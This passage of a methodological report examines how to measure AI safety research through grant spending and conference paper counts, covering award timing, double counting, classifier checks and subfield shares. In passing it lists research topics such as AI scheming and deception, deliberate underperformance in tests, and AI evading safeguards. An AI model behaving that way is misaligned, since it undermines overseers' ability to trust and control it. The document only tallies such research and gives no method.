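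Using several models does not replace this check. In Koomullil's sample, all three language models disagreed with the readers' final decision on 3.8 percent of descriptions, compared with the 0.2 percent expected if the models made mistakes independently. An analyst who accepted every unanimous label would have kept those errors.

### Later figures for NSF and other funders

The Federation's estimates are out of date because the last awards in its sample are from September 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme made any awards. No later study seems to have repeated the estimate for NSF, and the more recent official figures measure different things.

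The old estimate of 12 percent covers only NSF's computing directorate. According to NSF's budget document *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that directorate had $342 million of the agency's $636 million for AI in fiscal 2024, or 54 percent. If 12 percent of the directorate's AI money still went to trustworthy AI, that would be about $41 million. Applying the same percentage to all of NSF would give $76 million, but nobody has measured the share in the other directorates. If they funded no trustworthy AI, NSF's overall share would be about 6.5 percent.

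The estimate is even less informative about the federal government as a whole. NSF's *AI Impacts* reports that the agency provides roughly 25 percent of federal support for AI research at US colleges and universities. The summary table in the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) marks 11 of 21 agencies as working on the safety and security of AI systems. Each mark means only "some level of effort", so an agency with one small project gets the same mark as one with a large programme.

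The closest European figure comes from research by the consultancy Eticas. The European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* reports that 30.3 percent of the European Union's AI-related calls for proposals from 2007 to 2020 mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. This figure doesn't show that the EU gave trustworthy AI two or three times NSF's share, because it counts calls rather than money, and a call can mention ethics once and fund projects on something else. A comparable estimate would also need a reliable total for AI spending, but Warso and Keser's *From frameworks to factories* found no consistent EU-wide method for identifying that spending.

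An updated estimate for NSF could start with the Federation's 500 published awards. Two people would relabel them without looking at the original categories, so that differences between the old and new readers' judgement aren't mistaken for a change in NSF's funding. They would then label a sample of newer awards by the same rules. A language model could classify all the awards from both periods, with its errors corrected separately for each period.

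## Turning awards into yearly spending without double counting

Most awards last several years, so an analyst has to decide which years to assign the money to. That choice can make steady funding look like a sharp rise or fall. Several funders may also record the same money, so adding up their records can count it more than once.

### Three ways to date an award

Suppose NSF signs a five-year, $5 million award in August 2021 for a project that will run from October 2021 to September 2026. US fiscal years begin on 1 October, so NSF signs the award in fiscal 2021 but the project starts in fiscal 2022. NSF commits $1.4 million at signing and $0.9 million in each of the next four fiscal years. The table shows three ways to record this award in a yearly series, in millions of dollars.

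| Fiscal year | Whole amount when signed | Yearly obligations | Even spreading over the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Counting the whole award in the year it was signed shows when the funder made its decision, which suits a study of priorities. Counting obligations shows how much of each year's budget the award used. Spreading the amount evenly over the award's term gives the best rough guide to when the researchers were at work, although projects often spend slowly at first while they hire people.

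Even the "first year" of an award is ambiguous. NSF's *Chapter VI*, the awards chapter of its grant rules, defines the award date as the day an NSF officer signs the award and the start date as the first day the recipient can normally charge costs. In the example, these dates fall in different fiscal years, so two analysts who both assign the whole award to its first year could choose different years.

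Recording a multi-year grant entirely in the year it was awarded can distort yearly totals. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Suppose the funder's other safety grants come to a steady $10 million a year. Entering the whole Berkeley grant in 2021 raises that year's total by 110 percent, to $21 million. The total then falls by 52 percent in 2022, even though the centre has as much to spend as before. If the analyst spreads the grant evenly, it adds $2.2 million a year and the total stays at $12.2 million from 2021 to 2025.

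Spreading awards over several years can distort the totals at the start and end of the data. Suppose a funder makes one $5 million, five-year award every year, so its true spending is a constant $5 million a year. If the analyst's records begin with the awards made in 2021, the spread total is $1 million in 2021, $2 million in 2022 and so on up to $5 million in 2025. Spending appears to grow fivefold only because the records leave out older awards that were still running. To avoid this, the analyst needs records going back at least four years before the series begins. The totals for future years will also fall, because they include only awards that the funder has already made.

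### What NSF's amounts mean

NSF's page for each award lists the total intended amount, the amount awarded to date and the obligations for each fiscal year. With a standard grant, NSF commits the full sum at the start, so the first two figures normally match. With a continuing grant, NSF provides a set level of support for a first period and states that it intends to provide more if money is available. It can reduce the later instalments, though this is rare according to its rules.

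The intended amount is better for studying funding decisions. In the example, the amount awarded to date was $1.4 million in 2021 and reached $5 million only in 2025. An analyst who assigned these running totals to the year each grant was signed would find older continuing grants more than three times as large as identical new ones, and might conclude that funding was shrinking.

Other changes affect an award's dates or total. A supplement adds money to an existing award, while a renewal is a new award that starts when the old one ends. A university can also extend most grants once by up to 12 months without extra money. If the analyst then spreads a five-year, $5 million award over six years, the yearly figure drops from $1 million to $0.83 million, including for years the analyst has already published.

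According to the *Codebook* for NSF's public dashboard, obligations for a year include instalments and supplements on earlier awards, but the award count covers only new ones. Dividing obligations by the award count therefore doesn't give the average size of an award.

Obligations can also jump when an agency changes how it pays. In fiscal 2025 NSF committed $387 million to its Graduate Research Fellowships, 69 percent more than the year before, while the number of new fellowships fell by 26 percent, from 2,036 to 1,500. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks disruptions to US research grants, traced the increase to forward funding, because NSF began committing all three years of a fellowship at once instead of one year at a time. Payments to universities rose by only 6 percent.

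NSF made a similar change to its research grants. According to Briefly's summary of an analysis by *Science* magazine, new continuing grants fell from 2,600 to 1,100 in fiscal 2025, and NSF forward-funded some existing ones. The agency's total commitments stayed level at about $8.17 billion. Obligations for an AI safety subfield could therefore rise in 2025 and fall in 2026 even if the same researchers continued the same projects.

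Adding up running totals can also double count federal contract spending. Federal Spending Transparency, the documentation for the government's spending data, explains that the original source for contracts on USAspending has a separate entry for each action. Suppose a $5 million contract has five entries, each committing another $1 million. If each entry also gives a running total, adding those totals produces $15 million (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5). The analyst should add only the newly committed amounts.

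### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for the $20 million programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. It offered $10 million in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024 for research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that use machine learning. Open Philanthropy describes its $5 million as a grant to NSF, which "will regrant the funds" to research projects. That money therefore appears in both Open Philanthropy's records and NSF's awards to universities. Adding the $5 million grant to the programme's $20 million gives $25 million, 25 percent too much.

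NSF announced the first round's 11 projects as a $10.9 million NSF investment, although part of that money was private. If the private share was a quarter, as in the whole programme, about $2.7 million came from Open Philanthropy. The call for proposals also names Good Ventures as a partner, but Good Ventures is Open Philanthropy's main funder, so it shouldn't count as a third source.

NSF decided which projects received the $20 million, and the donors could only observe the review. A study of what NSF chose to support can therefore attribute the full amount to NSF's decisions, while a study of who paid should attribute $15 million to NSF and $5 million to the donors. NSF's dashboard counts only the agency's direct appropriations as obligations, so that figure should exclude the donors' $5 million. The dashboard's award count should still include the programme's awards, because donations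 supplied less than half of the money.

Counting award records can also overstate the number of projects, because collaborating institutions can submit separate linked proposals and NSF then makes an award to each institution. Six of the 11 first-round projects involved two or three institutions. If all six used linked proposals, the round produced 18 award records, 64 percent more than the number of projects. The dollar total would still be correct, because each record normally covers only one institution's part. Linked awards usually share a title and an abstract, so they are quite easy to group.

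When a researcher moves to another university, the move can create another record for the same award. GrantEngine, a commercial grant-search site, reproduces an NSF abstract that credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy. The award number begins with 26, NSF's prefix for fiscal 2026, but the programme's last deadline was in January 2024, so the record is probably the remainder of an older award that moved with its researcher. Searching NSF's abstracts for "Open Philanthropy" can also find awards that the two funders paid for together.

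The call specified standard grants lasting up to three or four years. Obligations are therefore about $10 million in each of the two award years and zero afterwards. If the projects in each round began the following October and lasted four years, their spending would be $2.5 million in fiscal 2024, $5 million a year from 2025 to 2027, and $2.5 million in 2028. Spending would reach its peak in 2025, the first year with no new obligations.

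### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research led by the UK's AI Security Institute, is harder to untangle because it has more than a dozen backers. The fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026 UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £12 million more, for a total of £27 million. Several backers also made announcements of their own:

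| Date | Announcement | Amount | Relation to the £27 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Launch of the fund | Over £15 million | Included |
| July 2025 | Canada's contribution | C$1 million (about £0.55 million) | Probably included in the launch total |
| February 2026 | Commitment by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation | C$1 million | Apparently Canada's contribution again |
| February 2026 | Additional funding | £12 million | Included |
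| February 2026 | OpenAI's grant | $7.5 million (£5.6 million) | Included in the additional funding |

Adding OpenAI's grant and one Canadian contribution to the fund's total gives about £33.2 million, which is 23 percent too high. Also counting the £15 million launch as a separate programme raises the sum to £48.2 million, nearly 80 percent too high. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant created no new programme and only let the fund support more of the proposals experts had already reviewed.

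OpenAI's grant is private, so public money can account for at most about £21.4 million of the £27 million. The true figure must be lower, because Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropies also contributed. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits from Amazon. If the £27 million includes those credits at full value, the public part is at most £16.4 million. Some of the public money is Canadian and Australian. A reader could easily miss this in *The Alignment Project*, an entry in the UK government's official grants directory, which describes the whole original pool as a "£15 million global fund".

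Some backers on the list pass on other people's money, so the list alone doesn't show who paid. OpenAI reports that Renaissance Philanthropy, one of the backers, is helping to administer its grant, so a payment recorded under Renaissance's name could be OpenAI's money. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, another backer, pools money from donors, so an analyst who has already counted those donors would count the same money twice by adding the fund's payments.

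### Following money through several funders

Canada's contribution passed through more stages. The federal government announced C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024. CIFAR received C$27 million from the government for a research programme, apparently out of that sum (CIFAR, 2024). The C$1 million for the Alignment Project came through CIFAR. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive C$165,000 for one year, or C$660,000 together. Adding all four stages gives C$78.7 million, although the government announced only C$50 million.

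An analyst can avoid double counting by counting money only where it enters the field or only where it reaches researchers. The first method shows who paid, while the second gives better information about subjects and dates, since an intermediary may hold money for a year or more before choosing projects. An analyst who mixes the two needs to subtract every grant from one included funder to another. For example, Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so adding the two funders' totals for that year would count that part twice.

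Announcements also differ from awards and payments. In February 2026 the UK government described the Alignment Project's £27 million as "now available". In March the AI minister told Parliament that the consortium was distributing "up to £27m" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). By August the fund had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. None of these statements shows how much the researchers had received. The four Canadian projects may get a second year of funding, but extending all four would bring their total to C$1.32 million, more than the C$1 million commitment.

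In February the institute also expected to open a second application round that summer. By August it said on its website that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. An analyst who had entered a second £27 million for 2026 would have counted money that nobody awarded.

### Terminated awards

In 2025 NSF began to cancel grants that did not match its new priorities. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) explains that the agency changes a terminated award's end date to the date of termination and pays allowable costs up to that point. A program that automatically spreads each award between its start and end dates can then greatly overstate yearly spending. Suppose NSF cancels a $5 million, five-year award after two years, when the university has spent $2 million. Spreading the original $5 million over the shortened period gives $2.5 million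 a year, more than double the correct figure of $1 million.

Estimates of the lost money depend on how and when it is valued. NSF's own list contained 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion on 21 May 2025, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*, a report by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. The $1.4 billion probably includes money the universities had already spent. A court order restored some of the awards in June. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) estimates the lost funding at $693 million.

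By June 2026 the estimate had risen to $762 million. In *NSF grant data update*, Scott (2026) explains that Grant Witness had started recording the spent and remaining amounts as of an award's first disruption, so later payments no longer reduce the recorded loss. Some of the 10 percent increase may come from 19 new terminations in April and May, but an analyst who compared the two totals without knowing about the new method would probably overestimate their effect.

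These national totals are also a poor guide to AI safety. NSF's education directorate accounted for $888 million of the $1.4 billion on the May 2025 list, so an analyst has to check each safety award against the list of terminations. Grant Witness (2026) warns that suspensions don't appear in public grant records and that NSF has not updated its list since June 2025. Comparing an award's current end date with the one in an older saved copy of its record can reveal some unlisted terminations, but not suspensions.

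### Prices, currencies and unfinished years

If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a funder that keeps its safety budget at $10 million can buy 14 percent less research after five years. The analyst should therefore adjust a long series for inflation, but only after assigning the money to years, because a project pays its later salaries at later prices. Shares don't need the adjustment if the numerator and denominator cover the same year.

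Changes in exchange rates can make steady funding appear to rise or fall. For example, £27 million is worth $32.4 million at $1.20 to the pound and $36.5 million at $1.35. Using one fixed rate for the whole series removes this effect. The analyst also has to check which country's dollar a source uses. At the rates in the announcements by OpenAI and the Government of Canada (2025), CIFAR's "$1M" is about US$730,000, so reading it as US dollars overstates it by more than a third.

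Countries' budget years differ too. The Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, which falls in Britain's 2025–26 financial year but in US fiscal year 2026. Calendar years are usually simplest for international comparisons when the records give exact dates.

Data for the latest year are usually incomplete. In June 2026, Eos (2026) reported that NSF had made roughly half as many awards as by the same date in fiscal 2025, and an eighth as many as in all of that year. Most of the almost 90 percent drop in the second comparison reflects the months still left in the fiscal year.

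Comparing the same date in each year is much better, but the choice of earlier years still matters. Partway through fiscal 2026, the Association of American Universities counted 2,179 grants, 42 percent fewer than at the same point in fiscal 2025 but 63 percent fewer than the average for 2021 to 2024. Even a same-date comparison can exaggerate the fall if awards are made later than usual. But on 9 September, with less than a month of the fiscal year left, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) still reported a shortfall in research grants of over 40 percent compared with recent years.

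### A procedure for a clean series

The order of the steps matters, because an early mistake can be hard to see once the money is in yearly totals.

1. Choose a timing rule that fits the question, and state which calendar or fiscal year the series uses.
2. Save a dated copy of the records. For a spread series, include every award that was still running in the first year.
3. Reduce the records to one row per award. To count projects, also group linked and transferred awards.
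4. Note who supplied the money, who chose the project and who received the final grant. Count each sum at only one point in the chain, and label mixed funds as mixed if their public share is unknown.
5. Replace announced sums with awarded amounts. For a series of spending, reduce each terminated award to what the recipient actually spent.
6. Assign the money to years.
7. Adjust for inflation in the original currency, then convert everything at a single exchange rate.
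8. Mark unfinished years, and compare them only with the same part of earlier years.
9. Repeat the calculation with a second timing rule. If a rise or fall appears under only one of them, check whether a few large awards or a change in payment methods caused it before treating it as a change in support for AI safety.

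## Counting papers and comparing the counts

Annual paper counts don't have to account for instalments or supplements, as grant spending series do, but the results vary widely between studies. Recent estimates of AI safety's share of AI research range from about 2 to 12 percent, and estimates of how much that share grew between 2022 and 2025 range from a third to sixfold. Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as safety and where it looks for papers.

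### Corpus, credit and dates

A corpus of all journal articles, conference papers and preprints covers the most work, but it may include the same paper several times. According to the *Documentation* for its collection of more than 280 million articles, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) merges two records if, for example, both their titles and their abstracts match. It gives the merged article the earliest year in any of its sources. A paper that came out as a preprint in October 2022 and at a conference in May 2023 is therefore dated 2022 in ETO's data, but 2023 in a count of conference papers.

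*Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller's study of twelve conferences, excludes preprints. They haven't passed peer review, and authors often post them while waiting for a conference's decision, so including them could count the same paper twice. As a result, new work enters the data late, and work that never reaches a conference doesn't enter at all.

Papers with authors in several countries need a separate counting rule. Full counting credits each country with a whole paper, while fractional counting divides one credit among the countries. Suppose that of 100 papers, 40 are by American teams, 40 are by Chinese teams, and 20 are joint. Full counting gives each country 60 percent, and fractional counting gives each 50 percent. If joint papers rise to 40 and each country's solo papers fall to 30, full counting raises both countries to 70 percent, although neither country's output has grown relative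 to the other's.

ETO uses full counting, which credits a paper once to each country where it has an author. The *Documentation* for ETO's Research Almanac, a website that tracks research trends, gives the example of a paper with two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo, which counts as one American article and one Japanese article. Country shares can therefore add up to more than 100 percent. The counting method also affects totals for organisations. A public tracker launched in 2026 covers safety papers at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It lists Google DeepMind authors on 107 safety papers but counts the company as the lead on only 42.

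The tracker also shows that a count can grow much faster than a share. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, a factor of 15.5. But the conferences grew from 4,998 papers to 12,249, so the safety share rose only from 1.0 to 6.1 percent, a factor of about 6.

Incomplete years distort counts more than shares. The tracker's figures for 2026 cover ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS, which comes at the end of the year. They already include 999 safety papers, 34 percent more than in all of 2025. A fair comparison would use the same two conferences in both years. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of ten conferences, counts 7,033 papers at ICLR and ICML in 2025. If 6.1 percent of those were about safety, there were about 430, and the number of safety papers at the two conferences grew by about 130 percent.

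Publishers don't always make gaps in their data obvious. Roytburg and Miller's study runs to 2025 but lacks that year's NeurIPS and ICML papers, so its 2025 total is too low. ETO's sources take time to add new articles. In a related dataset on international research, ETO flags years with materially incomplete data, according to its *Documentation*. Analysts should leave flagged years out of a trend.

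### Fourfold growth and a share of 2 percent

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output slightly more than quadrupled over that time (up 312 percent), but safety made up only about 2 percent of AI research. Both figures can be right because the rest of AI research was growing too.

These figures don't show that the share stayed level. Suppose the 2 percent is an average for the whole period, and AI research doubled from 250,000 articles in 2018 to 500,000 in 2023. With steady growth in both series, 45,000 safety articles would be 2.1 percent of the six-year total, but the yearly share would have doubled from 1.3 to 2.7 percent. The share would have stayed level only if AI research had also quadrupled. Rounding can also hide a large change, since "about 2 percent" could mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5 percent.

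Tests of the classifier behind these figures can't establish how many of the 45,000 articles are about safety. In the tests, 73 percent of the articles it flagged were about safety, and it flagged 80 percent of the safety articles. But ETO drew some of the test articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, so safety was much more common among them than in AI research generally. The published scores imply that about 30 percent of the test articles were about safety and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the others. If it made that error as often across all AI research, it would flag at least 13 percent of articles, but it flagged only 2 percent.

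ETO created the labels for training its classifier by combining 83 simple rules, some of which used an article's publication year. A rule that treats newer articles as more likely to be about safety could build some of the growth in the trend into the labels. Retraining the classifier without the year-based rules would show how much they matter.

### Did the American share really fall?

ETO's figures by country changed sharply between two releases. The earlier release, *The state of global AI safety research*, covers 2017 to 2022, and five of those six years also appear in the later one.

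| | 2017 to 2022 | 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 |
| With American authors | 40% | 30% |
| With Chinese authors | 12% | 12% |
| With European authors | 19% | 18% |

If ETO's data for the five shared years had stayed the same, the whole difference would come from dropping 2017 and adding 2023. The total rose by 15,000 articles, so 2023 would have had 15,000 more than 2017. American articles rose from about 12,000 to 13,500, so 2023 would have had about 1,500 more of those.

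The earlier release reports growth of 315 percent from 2017 to 2022. If that growth was steady, 2017 had about 2,200 articles, of which perhaps 880 were American. 2023 would then have had about 17,200 articles, of which 2,380 (14 percent) were American. American output would have dropped by about a third in one year while world output nearly doubled. Even if every article from 2017 had been American, the American share in 2023 would have been at most about 22 percent.

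A collapse like this is hard to believe, so ETO's data for the earlier years probably changed as well. In the later release, ETO describes American authors of highly cited articles as dropping "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans, but the published American share fell from 58 to 44 percent while the European share rose from 15 to 17 percent. ETO may have been comparing the new figures with a revised version of the old ones.

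Missing affiliations are one possible cause. ETO keeps articles without affiliations in its totals but may leave these articles out of the country counts, so adding many of them would lower the American share. But it should also lower the other shares. If the United States fell from 40 to 30 percent for this reason, China would fall from 12 to 9 and Europe from 19 to 14, and neither fell nearly that far. For this explanation to hold, the missing affiliations would have to be mainly American. Alternatively, many of the added articles could come from other parts of the world.

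Changes to affiliation data can be very large. *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that OpenAlex, an open research database that ETO uses, restored institution identifiers for about 20 million works. That repair is too recent to explain ETO's two releases, but it could shift country shares in a study that takes institutions directly from OpenAlex. To measure a real change, an analyst should take all the years from one version of the data. ETO has since updated the Almanac with data through 2024, and recalculating the American share for each year from that version would be a much better test than comparing the two releases.

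### Three counts of conference papers

The conference tracker uses DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, to sort every accepted paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The classes are AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities.

Silva and Oduro examined whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities. They classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 in two stages, also with DeepSeek models. The first stage selected candidate papers on safety and ethics, and the second removed those that discussed safety or ethics only in passing. The conferences they covered include the tracker's three, another large AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics.

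In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that researchers neglect harms such as chatbot addiction and loss of skills. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords to see what researchers study instead.

| Count | What counts as safety | Conferences | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker | Research on misalignment and the most advanced AI | Three on machine learning | 1.0% (2022) | 6.1% |
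| Silva and Oduro | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI | Ten on AI, language and ethics | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Papers with terms for many kinds of harm, risk, bias and falsehood | Three on machine learning and five on language | About 9% (2022) | About 12% |

Different definitions of safety explain most of the gap between 6 and 12 percent. Chalkidis and Søgaard count false information, hate speech and unfair treatment as safety, while Silva and Oduro mostly assign them to ethics or reliability. At the seven AI and language conferences in Silva and Oduro's study, safety accounts for 6.4 percent of papers in 2025 and ethics for another 4.2 percent, for a total of 10.6 percent, not far from the keyword figure.

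The keyword search probably also catches papers unrelated to safety. One search term is "risk", which also appears in "empirical risk", a standard machine-learning term for a model's average error on its training data. Chalkidis and Søgaard narrowed some of their terms but had too many matches to check by hand. They consider the results good enough to show general trends but not exact numbers.

The choice of conferences matters less here. Silva and Oduro's safety share for 2025 is 6.4 percent with or without the three ethics conferences, which published only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers they counted. A wider corpus makes more difference. ETO defines safety much more broadly than the tracker does, yet its share is only about 2 percent. This is partly because its data end in 2023, when the tracker's share was still 1.5 percent. ETO's denominator also includes AI research from every field,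 including applications in subjects such as medicine, where safety papers are probably rarer than at the main AI conferences.

The different definitions also explain the difference in growth. Suppose the keywords matched all of the tracker's safety papers, and such papers were equally common at the language conferences. Subtracting them from the keyword totals would leave other matches at about 8 percent of all papers in 2022 and 6 percent in 2025. The number of these other matches would still have roughly doubled, from about 540 to 1,060, but the total number of conference papers grew faster. The share of papers on the most advanced AI could therefore grow sixfold while the share in the broader category that includes them grew by only a third.

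Silva and Oduro's thirteenfold rise in safety's share since 2020 starts from a tiny figure, only 34 safety papers, as does the Federation of American Scientists' multiple for privacy funding. This makes both multiples weak. If 10 of the 34 papers were included by mistake, the rise would be eighteenfold. Silva and Oduro also report that the share of first-stage candidates was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share every year. Counting all the candidates would make the rise only about fourfold, from roughly 2 to 8 percent. The share rises by about 6 percentage points with either count.

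### Similar totals from different papers

Two studies can report similar shares of safety papers while classifying most of those papers differently. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 3.4 percent of papers have at least one safety keyword. Silva and Oduro classed 3.1 percent of theirs as safety. But when Silva and Oduro looked up Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own data, they found 1,882 of them and had classed only 27 percent of those as safety. They had classed 31 percent as reliability, 32 percent as general machine learning and 10 percent as ethics.

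Roytburg and Miller's definition includes robustness and explainability for all kinds of models, which accounts for the papers under reliability. According to Silva and Oduro, some of the papers under general machine learning use safety terms in another sense. The two studies agree much more on ethics, where 81 percent of the matched papers have the same label in both.

A definition can also determine a result in advance. None of the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro classify as safety research names Black communities in its abstract. But Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this result follows partly from their rules, which classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and found that only 3 describe the racial harm in safety terms. That check is stronger evidence because it doesn't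 depend on how the papers were first sorted.

The close match between 6.1 and 6.4 percent shows that the procedure gives stable results, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because the two studies share much of their data and method. About 59 percent of Silva and Oduro's papers come from the tracker's three conferences, and for 2020, 2022 and 2023 the two studies have the same number of papers from those conferences. Both studies gave DeepSeek models only titles and abstracts, and the names of the four classes and most of the subfields are nearly identical. If DeepSeek's models tend to misclassify a certain kind of abstract, both totals will be wrong in the same direction.

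Silva and Oduro tested their labels with Gemma, a language model from a different family. The two models' labels matched 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper as a candidate, with a kappa of 0.89. They matched 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was central to the paper, but kappa was only 0.46. This second decision affects the total greatly because it removed 31 percent of the safety candidates.

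One of the researchers then judged all 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's own label in 96 cases, or 73 percent. On whether safety or ethics was central, the study's label was right in 29 of 34 cases, which is reassuring given the low kappa. On whether to keep a paper as a candidate, it was right in only 12 of 30. The other 18 papers had been kept when they should have been dropped, though the second stage can remove such papers.

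These checks leave out any paper that both models misjudged in the same way. They also rely on a single reader who saw only titles and abstracts.

### Comparing subfields

The tracker and the study by Silva and Oduro divide safety research into similar subfields. The table gives each subfield's share of safety papers over the full period each source covers, 2019 to 2026 for the tracker and 2020 to 2025 for the study.

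| Subfield | Conference tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28% | 35% |
| Alignment training | 20% | 18% |
| Adversarial robustness | 13% | 6% |
| Red-teaming | 12% | 19% |
| Safeguards | 9% | 6% |
| Scalable oversight | 7% | 5% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 2.4% | 0.5% |

The shares for adversarial robustness and red-teaming differ most between the two columns, but their combined share is 25 percent in both. Many papers describe an attack on a language model and could fit under either heading. An analyst who compares the two sources should merge these subfields, because an apparent shift from robustness to red-teaming may only reflect a change of source.

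The early years are harder to reconcile. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and the closely related field of model monitoring already made up 56 percent of safety papers in 2020. This is probably because Silva and Oduro class the robustness of narrow image-recognition models as reliability rather than safety, and much early robustness research used such models. The tracker probably counted more of that research as safety.

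The numbers are also small. Silva and Oduro's 56 percent is 19 papers out of 34, and they mark the shares for years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. The tracker has only 105 safety papers for 2020 to 2022 combined. Reclassifying 20 papers between safety and reliability could change which subfield comes first. A study of how interests shifted should therefore start in 2023 or later, or treat the earlier years as a single period.

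Interpretability and monitoring fell from 56 percent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, but the number of papers on these topics rose from 19 to about 417. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, fell from 18 percent to 0.6 percent. Silva and Oduro describe it as having almost disappeared, but the number of papers went from 6 to about 8. Its share fell because the rest of the field grew much faster.

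### Catastrophic risk and work outside conferences

Silva and Oduro find that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, cover four subjects related to catastrophic risk: dangerous-capability evaluation, biological risk, scheming and deception by AI systems, and control (ways to get useful work safely from an AI that may be trying to evade its safeguards). They conclude that the catastrophic risks used to make the public case for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed output.

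Part of the reason is that each paper counts under only one main subfield. A paper on detecting deception from a model's internal workings may count as interpretability, and one on stopping a chatbot from helping to make a weapon may count as safeguards. The 28 papers are therefore best read as a minimum. The tracker has 101 papers under the same four headings, or 4.3 percent of its total, which is still small but more than three times the share that the 28 papers make up. The tracker also includes 2026, so some of the difference may be recent growth.

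The choice of venues matters even more. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints, industry reports and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often benchmarks or company reports, so this choice excludes many of the places where they would appear.

A curated list of research from the year to November 2025 gives some idea of what is missing. It covers blog posts as well as papers. Its section *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* has 22 entries on control, compared with 2 papers in Silva and Oduro's six years. The evaluation section of the list, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, contains these entries on related subjects:

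| Subject of the evaluation | Entries |
|---|---|
| Deception | 13 |
| Ability to complete long tasks independently | 13 |
| Deliberate underperformance in tests | 9 |
| Scheming | 7 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 6 |
| Self-replication | 3 |

With the 22 on control, that makes 73 entries from one year. Some may be the same work under two headings, and some probably reached a conference later, so 73 is an upper limit for the separate projects on this list. The list is also incomplete, because its compilers kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links and spent only about two hours on each topic. One research group complained that the titles given for three of its papers appeared to be invented, although the links were correct. Even with these faults, the list shows that people do study such risks.

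Company documents show the same trend. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched seven major developers' technical reports and system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. They found growing attention over the last two years to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Any mention counted, so the results don't measure how much research the companies did. But they show that an analyst who reads only conference papers will miss one of the main places where developers discuss these dangers.

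Silva and Oduro's claim therefore holds for the main tracks of the conferences they studied, but it would be wrong to extend it to AI safety research as a whole. Catastrophic risk is probably still a minority subject outside the conferences. The 73 entries are roughly a tenth of the list's links, even though its compilers focused on the dangers of very advanced AI.

Work outside conferences is best counted as a separate series. The same result may appear as a forum post, a preprint, a workshop paper and finally a conference paper, so adding the sources together could count it four times. Forum posts can also vary from a few paragraphs to work as substantial as a journal article, so the number of posts is a poor measure of effort.

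An analyst who wants a combined total has to group the versions of each work, and matching by title will miss some versions. Silva and Oduro could match only 79 percent of Roytburg and Miller's papers from the conferences both studies covered. The tracker's makers could not find the full texts of 45 ICML 2026 papers because the titles had changed so much before publication. Comparing authors and abstracts as well as titles would catch many of these cases, and the analyst can then date each work by its earliest version.

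## Checking whether the words changed or the work did

Grant and paper counts both rely mainly on titles and abstracts, so a change of vocabulary can look like a change of research. If a team relabels its "software reliability" project as "AI safety", safety funding appears to rise. If another team drops the word "bias" to avoid political trouble, fairness research appears to shrink. Language models now help write many abstracts, which also makes some words more common.

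### Terms that funders reward

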